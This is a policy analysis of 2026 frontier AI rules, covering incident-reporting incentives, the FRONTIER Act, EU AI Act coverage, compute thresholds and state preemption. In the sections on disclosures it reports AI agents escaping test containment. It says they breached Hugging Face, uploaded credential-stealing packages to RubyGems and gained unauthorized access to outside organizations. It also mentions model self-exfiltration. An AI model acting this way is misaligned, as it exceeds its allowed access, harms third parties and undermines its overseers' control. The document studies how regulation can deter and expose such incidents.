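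Most of what developers report stays confidential. California can share reports with the federal government, the legislature and some state agencies, but not with other developers exposed to the same failure, so it cannot send the kind of warning that makes aviation reporting useful. The public gets an annual summary. The FRONTIER Act would limit federal access to staff with a specific need to know, but any state attorney general could opt in to receive copies and could then sue the developer for breaking the reporting rules.

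The daily fine in the FRONTIER Act can discourage developers from reporting incidents once they have missed the deadline. A developer that comes forward 30 days late faces a penalty of up to $30 million. If it stays silent, has a 20% chance of discovery and would be 100 days late by then, its expected penalty is at most $20 million. The reporting section sets no discount for voluntary late reports, so a developer that misses the deadline may do better to keep hiding the incident. Congress could fix this by capping the penalty for developers that report late but before anyone discovers the violation.

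### Near misses and willful ignorance

Federal drafts have become stricter with each version. The June 2026 discussion draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident and left out deception by models. The July bill cut the deadline to 72 hours and added deception. The revision that Trahan summarized in November would also cover near misses, and incidents that a developer should have known about.

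Under the July text, the duty to report begins when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company that keeps poor logs learns few such facts and so has less to report. A "should have known" standard is meant to remove this advantage, but its effectiveness depends on how often officials could prove that a company should have known.

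Take the developer from the previous section's table, which expects to lose $10 million if it reports a dangerous flaw, and which has a 20% chance of discovery and a $50 million penalty for concealment. Not testing at all cost it only $2 million on average. Now let the same penalty apply to flaws it should have found, and let *k* be the probability that a court agrees it should have found this one. In millions of dollars, not testing costs

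0.2 × (10 + 50*k*) = 2 + 10*k*.

This exceeds $10 million only if *k* is above 80%. A vague standard would rarely give officials such good odds, and it might also punish a careful company for missing something that looks obvious in hindsight. A published list of tests that competent developers run would help with both problems, because companies would have little excuse for skipping a test and a good defense if they ran them all.

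Officials have less reason to halt a model after a near miss than after a harmful incident, because the safeguards worked in time, so reporting a near miss should do the developer little harm. But near misses are easy to hide, since nobody outside the company has suffered. If a hidden near miss has a 2% chance of being discovered, even a $10 million penalty for hiding it amounts to only $200,000 on average. Officials would therefore have to rely mostly on making reports easy to file and harmless to the company. A company that had to send a long report about every blocked escape might stop recording them.

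LawAI recommends that California require developers to report near misses that they consider material to public safety or national security. This would limit paperwork, but a developer could avoid reporting by never forming an opinion on whether a near miss is material. LawAI also proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would make such avoidance harder.

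### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

The main test of these rules so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

The Hugging Face breach did no physical damage, so SB 53 probably did not require a report. Executive Order N-9-26 has since directed California officials to recommend a definition of reportable incidents that covers loss-of-control incidents like this one. The FRONTIER Act's definition is broader but applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI notes that public data do not confirm whether the internal model mainly responsible for the breach exceeded that threshold. It proposes that developers report incidents involving any of their foundation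 models.

OpenAI did not report every incident to the AI Office. It did not report that in May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Uncertainty about what the law covers may partly explain this.

Euronews reported on 14 October 2026 that both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, but that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, as cited in Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The same day, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. She did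 not name the companies.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

### Whether the AI Act covers tests

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits, and "property" in the Act appears to mean physical objects. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for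 general-purpose models.

The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. They give the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights as an example, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The code of practice similarly covers breaches to which a model "directly or indirectly" led, but neither document binds a court.

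The other dispute is over whether the Act covers internal testing. The Act exempts research and applies to models placed on the EU market. OpenAI said the main model in the breach was not intended for public release. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have questioned this.

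LawAI offers the Commission a narrower argument based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the breach. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. If Sol brings the incident within the Act, LawAI argues, a useful report has to describe every model that played a significant role, including the internal one. LawAI adds that the Act requires developers to test their models adversarially, so it would be strange for the Act not to cover an accident during such a test.

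This argument may work for Hugging Face, but it makes the reporting duty depend on a launch date. If the internal model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker, even though the danger to outsiders could have been the same. LawAI suggests extending the duty to purely internal models that have a foreseeable and substantial impact in the EU, but doubts that the current Act supports this, so legislators may have to amend the Act.

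### Punishing or sparing companies that disclose

If the Commission fines OpenAI and Anthropic largely for what they revealed, other developers will have a reason not to disclose their next incident. OpenAI reported one incident but not another, and would be fined for the one it reported.

Sparing developers from liability for incidents they report would give them less reason to pay for better containment. A developer could run dangerous tests on a badly isolated network, report whatever escapes, and leave the hacked companies to pay for the damage.

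In the EU, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, but officials can still investigate what the report reveals. LawAI suggests that the AI Office promise to treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to focus on monitoring rather than sanctioning them.

The Commission could also reduce the fine for breaches that companies report. Suppose a company would pay $1.5 billion for a breach it had concealed. If officials had a 60% chance of finding out anyway, reporting would be cheaper on average as long as the fine for a reported breach stayed below $900 million. At a 10% chance, the limit would be $150 million. A hacked company can find traces of a break-in on its own systems, so discovery is probably much more likely for a breach like Hugging Face's than for an escape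 that never reaches an outsider. The Commission can therefore fine poor containment in cases like Hugging Face's without encouraging concealment. The reduced fine will have little effect, however, unless companies that conceal incidents actually pay more, and the Commission cannot fairly punish concealment until it has settled what developers must report.

A regulator's leniency also offers limited protection, because victims may still sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. LawAI sees a plausible argument for applying it to AI agents that break into other companies' systems, but courts would first have to resolve hard questions about intent and corporate responsibility. LawAI wants Congress to extend the law to developers that recklessly cause such break-ins. This would encourage developers to contain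 their agents better, but it would also increase the legal risk of reporting a break-in honestly.

So far, developers do not appear to have become more secretive in response to the EU inquiry. OpenAI has published a framework for sharing information voluntarily and has called for common global standards on incident reporting. But the Commission has not fined anyone yet, and developers may not keep their promises of voluntary disclosure after a large fine or under stronger competition. If the number of reports later fell, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was better containment or more concealment.

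### Employees as a second source

A developer is less likely to hide an incident if its own staff might report it. Legal protection for staff who report can make a large difference. In the previous section's example, ten employees each had a 5% chance of telling the government, so the chance that at least one would do so was about 40%. If fear of dismissal cut each person's chance to 2%, the combined chance would fall to about 18%.

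California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 both protect whistleblowers. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that both laws also require developers to tell covered employees about their rights and give them a reasonable way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Its comparison lists no such rules in New York's RAISE Act. The EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

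Proposed federal protection for whistleblowers weakened between June and July. The June discussion draft would have made the leading state rules against retaliation a national standard, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It covered employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI laws, so it might not have helped someone worried about a danger that no law mentioned. The July bill dropped this protection. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report a violation.

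The bill would let any member of the public, including a developer's employees, report a critical safety incident confidentially. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review reports from the public. The bill's reporting section would not stop a company from firing an employee who filed a report.

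## Rules that can change and rules that last

The EU's definition of a serious incident, which may not cover the Hugging Face breach, is part of the AI Act itself, so changing it takes a vote of the European Parliament and the member states. If the Commission could rewrite the definition alone, it might close the gap within weeks, but a later Commission that wanted to please the industry could reopen it just as quickly.

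Every rule for frontier AI trades off adaptability against durability, and the balance depends heavily on the kind of legal instrument the rule is in.

### Seven instruments, from hardest to easiest to change

The timings in the table are American, except for codes of practice, where the EU is the model.

| Instrument | Who can change it | How long it takes | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states | Usually years | Only a further amendment |
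| Statute | Congress and the president | Often years | A later Congress, or courts if it is unconstitutional |
| Agency rule | The agency, after public comment | Eight months to several years | The agency by the same procedure, courts, or Congress |
| Code of practice | The regulator and the experts who draft it | Months | The regulator, or companies that withdraw |
| Guidance | The agency alone | Weeks | The agency's next head |
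| Executive order | The president alone | A day, once somebody has drafted it | The next president, courts, or Congress |
| Voluntary agreement | The parties | Days or weeks | Either party |

Whoever can change a rule can nearly always repeal it, usually by the same procedure. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that an agency that had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars needed evidence and reasons for the repeal, as it would for a new rule. A slow procedure that protects good rules from hostile officials therefore also delays the repeal of bad rules.

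*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how long an American agency can take to make a rule. The White House may review an important draft rule for up to 90 days. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House may review the final version for up to another 90 days. These stages can take 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule or answer the comments. If the rule asks developers for new kinds of information, a separate paperwork law requires an approval that can take up to 208 days.

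The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write its first rules. Mark and Scher note that Congress can implicitly exempt a rule from White House review by setting a deadline too short for that review. The Act sets no deadline for later updates, so they would probably go through the full procedure. The agency would then write its first rules, when it knows least, faster than it could update them later.

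Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from the public comment, White House review and paperwork requirements. This would let an agency respond to a new danger in weeks, but it would also let a hostile agency head remove protections just as quickly. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", such as an emergency, when they issue or repeal rules. A 2012 survey by Congress's audit office found that agencies issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use the "good cause" exception to repeal rules they considered unlawful.

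### Why a government might tie its own hands

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) explains why even a well-meaning government may want rules it cannot easily change. A promise that was good policy when the government made it can become inconvenient to keep. In one of the paper's examples, a government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams there. People know that the government will protect them once enough houses are standing, so they build anyway.

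Suppose Congress gives five AI developers two years to secure their models' weights against foreign spies, at a cost of $200 million each, and threatens to shut down any that miss the deadline. If none of them has done the work by then, enforcing the rule would shut down the whole industry, so Congress will probably extend the deadline. Each developer can foresee this, so it has little reason to spend the money. If Congress could not extend the deadline, all five would spend the money and none would have to shut down.

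But a government that can never move a deadline will also have to enforce one that turns out to be a mistake. Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied this problem in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), using the case of someone who is tempted to overspend but may also need money for reasons no outsider can verify. Under fairly broad conditions, the best rule is a minimum savings requirement. For example, the person must save at least $100 of a $1,000 paycheck and may do anything with the rest. The requirement makes a real emergency harder to handle, but it prevents the worst overspending and leaves the person free to make most decisions.

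In related work, which Bengt Holmström began in the 1970s, researchers study how much discretion a legislature should give an agency. They usually conclude that an agency should have more discretion the more it knows beyond what legislators know, and the closer its aims are to theirs.

Suppose the right length for safety testing before release is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 30 days. Congress has to legislate now, before anyone knows which. The agency will learn the right length later, but it is slightly too friendly to the industry and always sets the period 5 days too short. A statute that fixes the period at 20 days will be wrong by 6.7 days on average, while the agency will be wrong by only 5, so Congress should let the agency decide. If the agency always set the period 8 days too short, the fixed statute would be better.

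Congress could do better still by letting this second agency choose any period of at least 15 days. The agency would choose 15, 15 and 22 days in the three cases and would be wrong by 6 days on average. A minimum helps here because the agency is tempted to test too little. An agency that tended to demand too much testing would need a maximum instead. Before Congress limits an agency's discretion, it therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about too little testing or too much.

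### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. If it falls by a factor *k* each year, then *t* years after a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, another developer can match it with

10²⁶/*k*ᵗ

operations. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, collects several estimates of this progress. One of them, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, which makes *k* about 2.7. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so *k* could be anywhere from 1.8 to 6.3. Another estimate uses the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test. After removing the effect of better hardware, it gives 3.2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts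 the range at roughly 2 to 6, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 3 as a cautious figure.

| Years later | Operations needed if *k* = 2 | If *k* = 3 | If *k* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

After two years at *k* = 3, a developer could match the original model with a ninth of the compute, and the FRONTIER Act would not cover the new model.

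The table may exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may come from growing training budgets rather than the passage of time. If some improvements help only in very large training runs, a developer with a small budget will gain less from them.

Meanwhile, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If Congress wants to cover only the models at the frontier, the threshold should rise to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years, which is 225 times the 1.1 × 10^25 needed to cover every model as capable as today's 10^26 model. The choice depends partly on whether society adapts. Once companies have repaired the software flaws that one model can find, a later model with the same skill does less damage, but help with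 making a pathogen probably stays dangerous for much longer.

Section 3(f) of the July 2026 U.S. House of Representatives bill lets the Under Secretary "increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Yet the bill also directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are normally a reason to lower a compute threshold. An Under Secretary who lowered the compute threshold anyway would probably lose in court. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers, and Mark and Scher expect them to demand clear authority from Congress for major AI rules.

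A threshold that can only rise assures small companies that the agency will not extend its reach to them later, which is a reasonable argument for it. But it offers no protection against regulatory capture, because a captured agency would want to raise the threshold, which the bill allows. If Congress worries more about capture than about an overreaching agency, it should make the threshold easy to lower and require strong evidence to raise it.

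The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can raise or lower this threshold, but Parliament or the member states can veto the change within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Commission can also classify an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities justify it. Even with the veto over threshold changes, officials have more discretion than under the FRONTIER Act.

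Even if Congress added a power to lower the threshold, the bill's timetable would limit that power's value. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, and a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If a threshold became too high just after a review, and the rulemaking stages then took the full 240 days, the new figure would apply about 3.1 years later. By then, at *k* = 3, the necessary compute would have fallen by a factor of 32. With yearly reviews, 60 days for comments and no waiting period, the factor would be under 4.

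Letting officials change the compute threshold may not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that officials also be able to replace the measure itself, for example if training compute stops being a useful sign of danger. The FRONTIER Act would not allow this. Even its tiers based on revenue and spending apply only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, so a company that spent billions on highly efficient smaller models would fall outside the Act.

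### Repeals, delays and rewritten policies

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than 15 months later (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026). He did not need a vote in Congress to do so. The order also had a weak legal basis in the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents secure supplies for national defense. Mark and Scher doubt that this law could support restrictions on releasing models.

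Some of the work survived the repeal. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute shortly after the order, and the new administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute's voluntary testing agreements with developers outlasted the presidential order, even though they were the easiest instrument to abandon. Both sides found the tests useful, and few politicians had reason to campaign against them. A regime's durability depends on who wants to keep it as well as on how hard it is to repeal. Trump's own order of June 2026 may also have lasting effects, since the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that the order's system for measuring dangerous abilities could one day support mandatory review.

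Europe put its rules in a statute, which made them harder, but not impossible, to change. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the duties until December 2027 for most of these systems and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

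This resembles the deadline that Congress could not credibly enforce. Companies that had prepared on time gained little from it, and others may now expect the next deadline to move as well. But enforcing duties without the standards that explained them would have been unfair, so the delay was also a sensible response to new information. An outsider cannot easily tell how much of the delay reflected new information and how much reflected a failure to hold to the deadline. The separate rules for general-purpose models kept their dates, even though the code of practice that explains them appeared in July 2025, two months late and only weeks before the rules took effect.

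Developers' own safety policies can change the fastest. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a strong pledge to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. The same revision committed the company to publishing regular risk reports, which are a useful source of information and include the one that METR later criticized. No outsider could have blocked either company's change.

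California's SB 53 makes such policies legally binding, but ARI points out that a company can discard a commitment by publishing a new policy. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to publicly justify any material change within 30 days. It would also have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements, which a company could not remove by editing its own policy.

### Fixed duties and scheduled reviews

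Legislators can put the duties they are sure about in a statute and leave the details to an instrument that is easier to change. The FRONTIER Act requires safety frameworks and lists the subjects they must cover, but leaves the minimum standard for each subject to an agency rule. Similarly, independent verification organizations would choose their own test methods. They would have to explain in advance how they will keep those methods up to date, and would lose their licenses if new technology made them obsolete.

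A hostile Under Secretary could still reduce the minimum standards to almost nothing. Congress could prevent this by writing a few of them into the statute and allowing the agency only to add to them. These should be requirements that are unlikely to become outdated, such as testing a model before release and keeping records of the results. A required list of particular tests would go out of date much sooner.

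Scheduled reviews make officials look at a rule before it causes trouble. The Under Secretary would have to review the rules for safety frameworks every year. SB 53 has a California agency write an annual report recommending changes to the law's key definitions. A review cannot change a statute by itself, but ARI thinks California's legislature could act on such advice, since it passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, whereas Congress can take years to update a law even when most members agree on the change. Where officials can change a rule themselves, publishing their reasons for leaving it alone at least gives critics something to challenge.

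### How expiry dates have performed

A law with an expiry date, or sunset clause, lapses unless legislators vote to keep it. This suits emergency orders, because a company gets its model back when the order lapses. Sunset clauses are less suited to safety statutes, because the public loses the statute's protection if legislators don't renew it.

The US program for securing chemical plants against terrorists lapsed in July 2023. The House of Representatives had just voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a single senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. An expiry date gives great power to anyone who can delay a vote, and wealthy companies would have a reason to use that power against a frontier AI law. Even without deliberate obstruction, a law that must be renewed every five years, with a 90% chance of passing each time, has only a 66% chance of surviving four renewals.

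Sunset clauses can also fail in the opposite way, because legislators may renew expiring powers automatically. In 2001 Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two was the basis for the secret phone records program, and Congress renewed it repeatedly before a leak revealed the program in 2013. The power's expiry in June 2015 forced the vote that ended the program. The expiry date led to reform only once voters and most legislators knew how the power was being used, so a sunset clause in a confidential AI regime might achieve little.

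Reviews on this scale also take a lot of work. Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990) reports that 36 American states had passed laws that made agencies expire unless legislators renewed them, and that a dozen had since repealed or suspended those laws. Reviewing a single frontier AI agency would take much less work, but legislators would still need enough technical help to judge what they were renewing.

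Expiry dates work better for parts of a law that can lapse without removing protection. For example, the June 2026 draft in Congress would have limited its block on state AI laws to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Defaults that tighten

A law can also become stricter if officials do nothing. In 1984 Congress banned the disposal of hazardous waste on land unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards by fixed dates. Companies that might otherwise have tried to delay the standards now needed them to avoid a complete ban. The agency issued the last set in May 1990, the month it was due.

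A frontier AI law could similarly cut its compute threshold by two-thirds every year unless the Under Secretary published evidence against the cut. Developers, who often know better than officials which smaller models are safe, would then have a reason to provide evidence. Congress could exempt developers that spend less than a certain amount, so that the lower threshold would not reach university laboratories and small companies.

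But politicians must be willing to let the automatic change happen. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that would cut doctors' Medicare payments whenever spending grew too fast. Between 2003 and 2014 it passed 17 laws to postpone the cuts, and in 2015 it abolished the formula. Politicians could tolerate a modest yearly reduction in a threshold more easily than a sudden ban on every untested model.

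### Budgets and terms of office

A statute can remain in force while the agency that enforces it runs out of money or staff. The June 2026 draft authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from 2027 to 2029 and gave it special powers to hire technical experts. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill gives the Under Secretary's office neither. Even with an authorization, Congress must vote separately to provide the money.

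Compulsory fees would be more reliable. Charging five developers in the FRONTIER Act's top tier $20 million each per year would raise $100 million annually, and each fee would be at most about 0.6% of the developer's average annual AI spending. If the statute set the amount, developers could not use the payments as a bargaining tool.

Independent funding gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau only limited protection from political change. Congress created the bureau after the 2008 financial crisis and let it draw money from the Federal Reserve so that it would not depend on annual budget votes. In early 2025 its acting director, who opposed much of its work, requested no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

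The bureau's director also had a five-year term and protection from dismissal without good cause. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down that protection because it limited the president's control over an agency with a single head. Courts would probably strike down the same protection for an Under Secretary with similar powers. The president could then dismiss the Under Secretary on the first day of a new term, as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's order, but the statute would remain for a successor to enforce.

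## One national rule or many state rules

If a federal statute leaves the states free to go further, legislators in California or New York can correct some of its mistakes without waiting for Congress. Without that freedom, the whole country depends on how well Congress wrote the statute.

### Floors, ceilings and partial preemption

Preemption, the displacement of state law by national law, can work as a floor or a ceiling. If Congress required developers to file a safety report every six months, a state could still demand one every three months under a floor, but not under a ceiling.

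The Clean Air Act uses both approaches. States may set stricter limits on factories than the federal ones, but they may not write their own standards for new cars. California is the exception, because it regulated car exhaust before the federal government did. It can ask the Environmental Protection Agency for a waiver to set stricter standards. Other states may adopt California's standards but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards.

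Preemption can also be partial. In AI, the usual proposal is to override state laws on how companies develop models but keep those on how people use them. A state could then regulate a hospital's use of a diagnostic chatbot, but not the tests that the developer runs before release. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many laws do not separate the two neatly. If a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm, it is regulating a product in use, but a company may have to retrain its model to comply.

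### What the American proposals would displace

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). An executive order in December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS.

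An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. It could argue that a state law burdens commerce between states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The threat of lawsuits also did not stop states from legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI.

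Congress has the power that the president lacks, and its members have proposed using it in very different ways.

| Measure | State laws it would displace | Effect on SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | None by itself | In force unless a court strikes them down | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Replaced by similar federal duties | Three years |
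| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | "New substantive obligations" on three subjects | Unclear, though the sponsors mean to replace them | None |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 summary | None that are stricter than federal law | Stricter provisions survive | Not applicable |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | None that are stricter than federal law | Stricter provisions survive | Not applicable |

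The last two proposals have no published text. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. But Stan reported that in September the Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would override state AI laws.

The full text of the July U.S. House bill is available, but its preemption clause is ambiguous. The bill covers disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. In these areas, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. The clause does not define "new". If it means "later than this Act", the three state laws would survive. If it means "additional to this Act", states could keep enforcing only the parts that duplicate federal law. Rep. Lori Trahan's office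 names all three laws as the clause's targets, which favors the second reading, but judges would look first at the bill's wording.

The clause also has gaps that its sponsors may not have intended. It protects developers of any AI model, while the federal duties start at 10^26 operations. If a more efficient model below that threshold could help someone make a pathogen, no state could require its developer to publish a safety plan, and federal law would not require one. But the clause would not forbid a state law that made developers install an off-switch, because such a law would not concern disclosure, audits or reporting. A court might still decide that the law conflicted with the Act as a whole. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois also fall outside the three subjects and would probably survive.

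Another weakness is that the clause has no start date of its own, so state duties could lapse while the Under Secretary of Commerce was still writing the federal rules. Congress could keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect. Developers would still have only one set of duties at a time.

### What uniformity is worth

The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* defends the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. There are few measurements of what such a patchwork costs, because California's law took effect only in January 2026. The best-known figure from a related field is an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that fifty different state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. Those fifty laws are hypothetical,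 and they would cover a huge number of businesses, while frontier AI laws cover only a handful.

The cost of complying with state AI laws depends more on how much the laws differ than on how many there are. Consider a developer that spends $3.3 billion a year on AI, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Suppose the first state law costs it $10 million a year, mostly for tests and a safety framework, and each additional state that accepts the same documents adds $1 million for lawyers and filings. Three state laws would then cost $12 million, or 0.4% of its AI spending, and fifty would cost $59 million, or 1.8%. If every state required its own tests and each law cost the full $10 million, fifty would cost $500 million, or 15%.

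The three state laws differ little so far. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judges their transparency provisions substantially identical. The largest difference is that Illinois requires outside audits, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep ownership information on file with the state, and New York lets its Department of Financial Services write some rules. Reporting deadlines differ, but a company that always meets the shortest one complies with all of them. The patchwork that the sponsors want to prevent therefore depends mostly on what other states do next.

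Harm that crosses state lines gives a stronger reason for a national rule. California has about 12% of the American population. Suppose a safety rule would cost California's economy $2 billion and prevent $10 billion of expected damage across the country. The country would gain $8 billion, but California would pay $2 billion for about $1.2 billion of protection, so it might reject the rule. Illinois, where none of the largest developers has its headquarters, could make the opposite mistake. It could favor a rule that cost California's economy $2 billion and prevented only $1 billion of harm nationwide, because Illinois would share the benefit and bear little of the cost.

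A developer also normally trains one model for the whole country. If one state requires 30 days of testing before release and the others require 10, the developer will probably test for 30 days everywhere. People in the other states would then live under a rule made by legislators they cannot vote for. They might welcome the extra safety, but they would also wait longer for the model.

Unlike state officials, federal officials also have access to classified intelligence about weapons and foreign spies, and Bullock argues that they have far more capacity to run a complicated technical program. A New York financial regulator supervising software companies in California may run into practical and constitutional limits.

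Sharing information with more overseers also makes it easier to steal. Both House proposals would let state attorneys general opt in to receive confidential material. In the earlier example, one office's copy of a security plan had about a 19% chance of leaking over three years. If ten state offices with the same weaknesses each kept a copy too, and all the risks were independent, the total would be

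1 − 0.81¹¹ ≈ 90%.

This is an argument against sending files to every state, but not against state rules. A state investigator could read the documents at the developer's office or ask federal officials to confirm a particular fact.

### When local variety is useful

Wallace Oates's *Fiscal Federalism* (1972) sets out the classic economic case for local decisions. Letting each area choose its own level of a service is at least as good as imposing a single level on all of them, provided that a central government cannot supply the service more cheaply and one area's choice does not affect its neighbors. If one town wants its library open 20 hours a week and another wants 40, a uniform 30 hours leaves each town 10 hours from what it wants.

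Frontier model development meets neither of Oates's conditions. Each state would have to hire its own experts, and a model that one lenient state allows can harm people everywhere. Many rules about use fit the conditions much better. Whether a school may let a chatbot grade essays mostly affects that school's pupils, and people in Utah and Massachusetts may reasonably want different answers. This is a good reason to preempt state rules on development and leave many rules on use to the states, even though lawyers will argue over where the line between them falls.

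### States as laboratories

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. CSIS makes a similar case for state AI bills. State experiments sometimes work as Brandeis hoped. Craig Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) studied children's health insurance and found that states tended to copy programs that had succeeded in covering poor children.

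Economists have found reasons to expect too few of these experiments. Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) that politicians who want to keep their jobs will often let another state go first. Suppose that testing a strict audit rule costs a state $40 million, and the lesson is worth $10 million to each of the fifty states. One trial would gain the country $460 million but lose the state running it $30 million, so every state waits. Koleman Strumpf's formal analysis in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002) found that central control can produce either more experimentation or less. Much depends on how alike the states are, since a state gains less by waiting if its neighbor's results would not apply to it.

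Steven Callander and Bård Harstad's *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015) adds that states choose which policies to test as well as whether to test any. If a state tests a policy that suits its neighbors, they will wait and copy the result. If it tests one that suits only itself, it pushes them to run their own experiments, but then the states learn little from each other. The country would be better off if the experiments were more alike. Callander and Harstad propose that the national government impose a common policy only after the states have experimented. States then compete to have their own policy chosen, and a policy that doesn't suit the rest of the country is unlikely to win.

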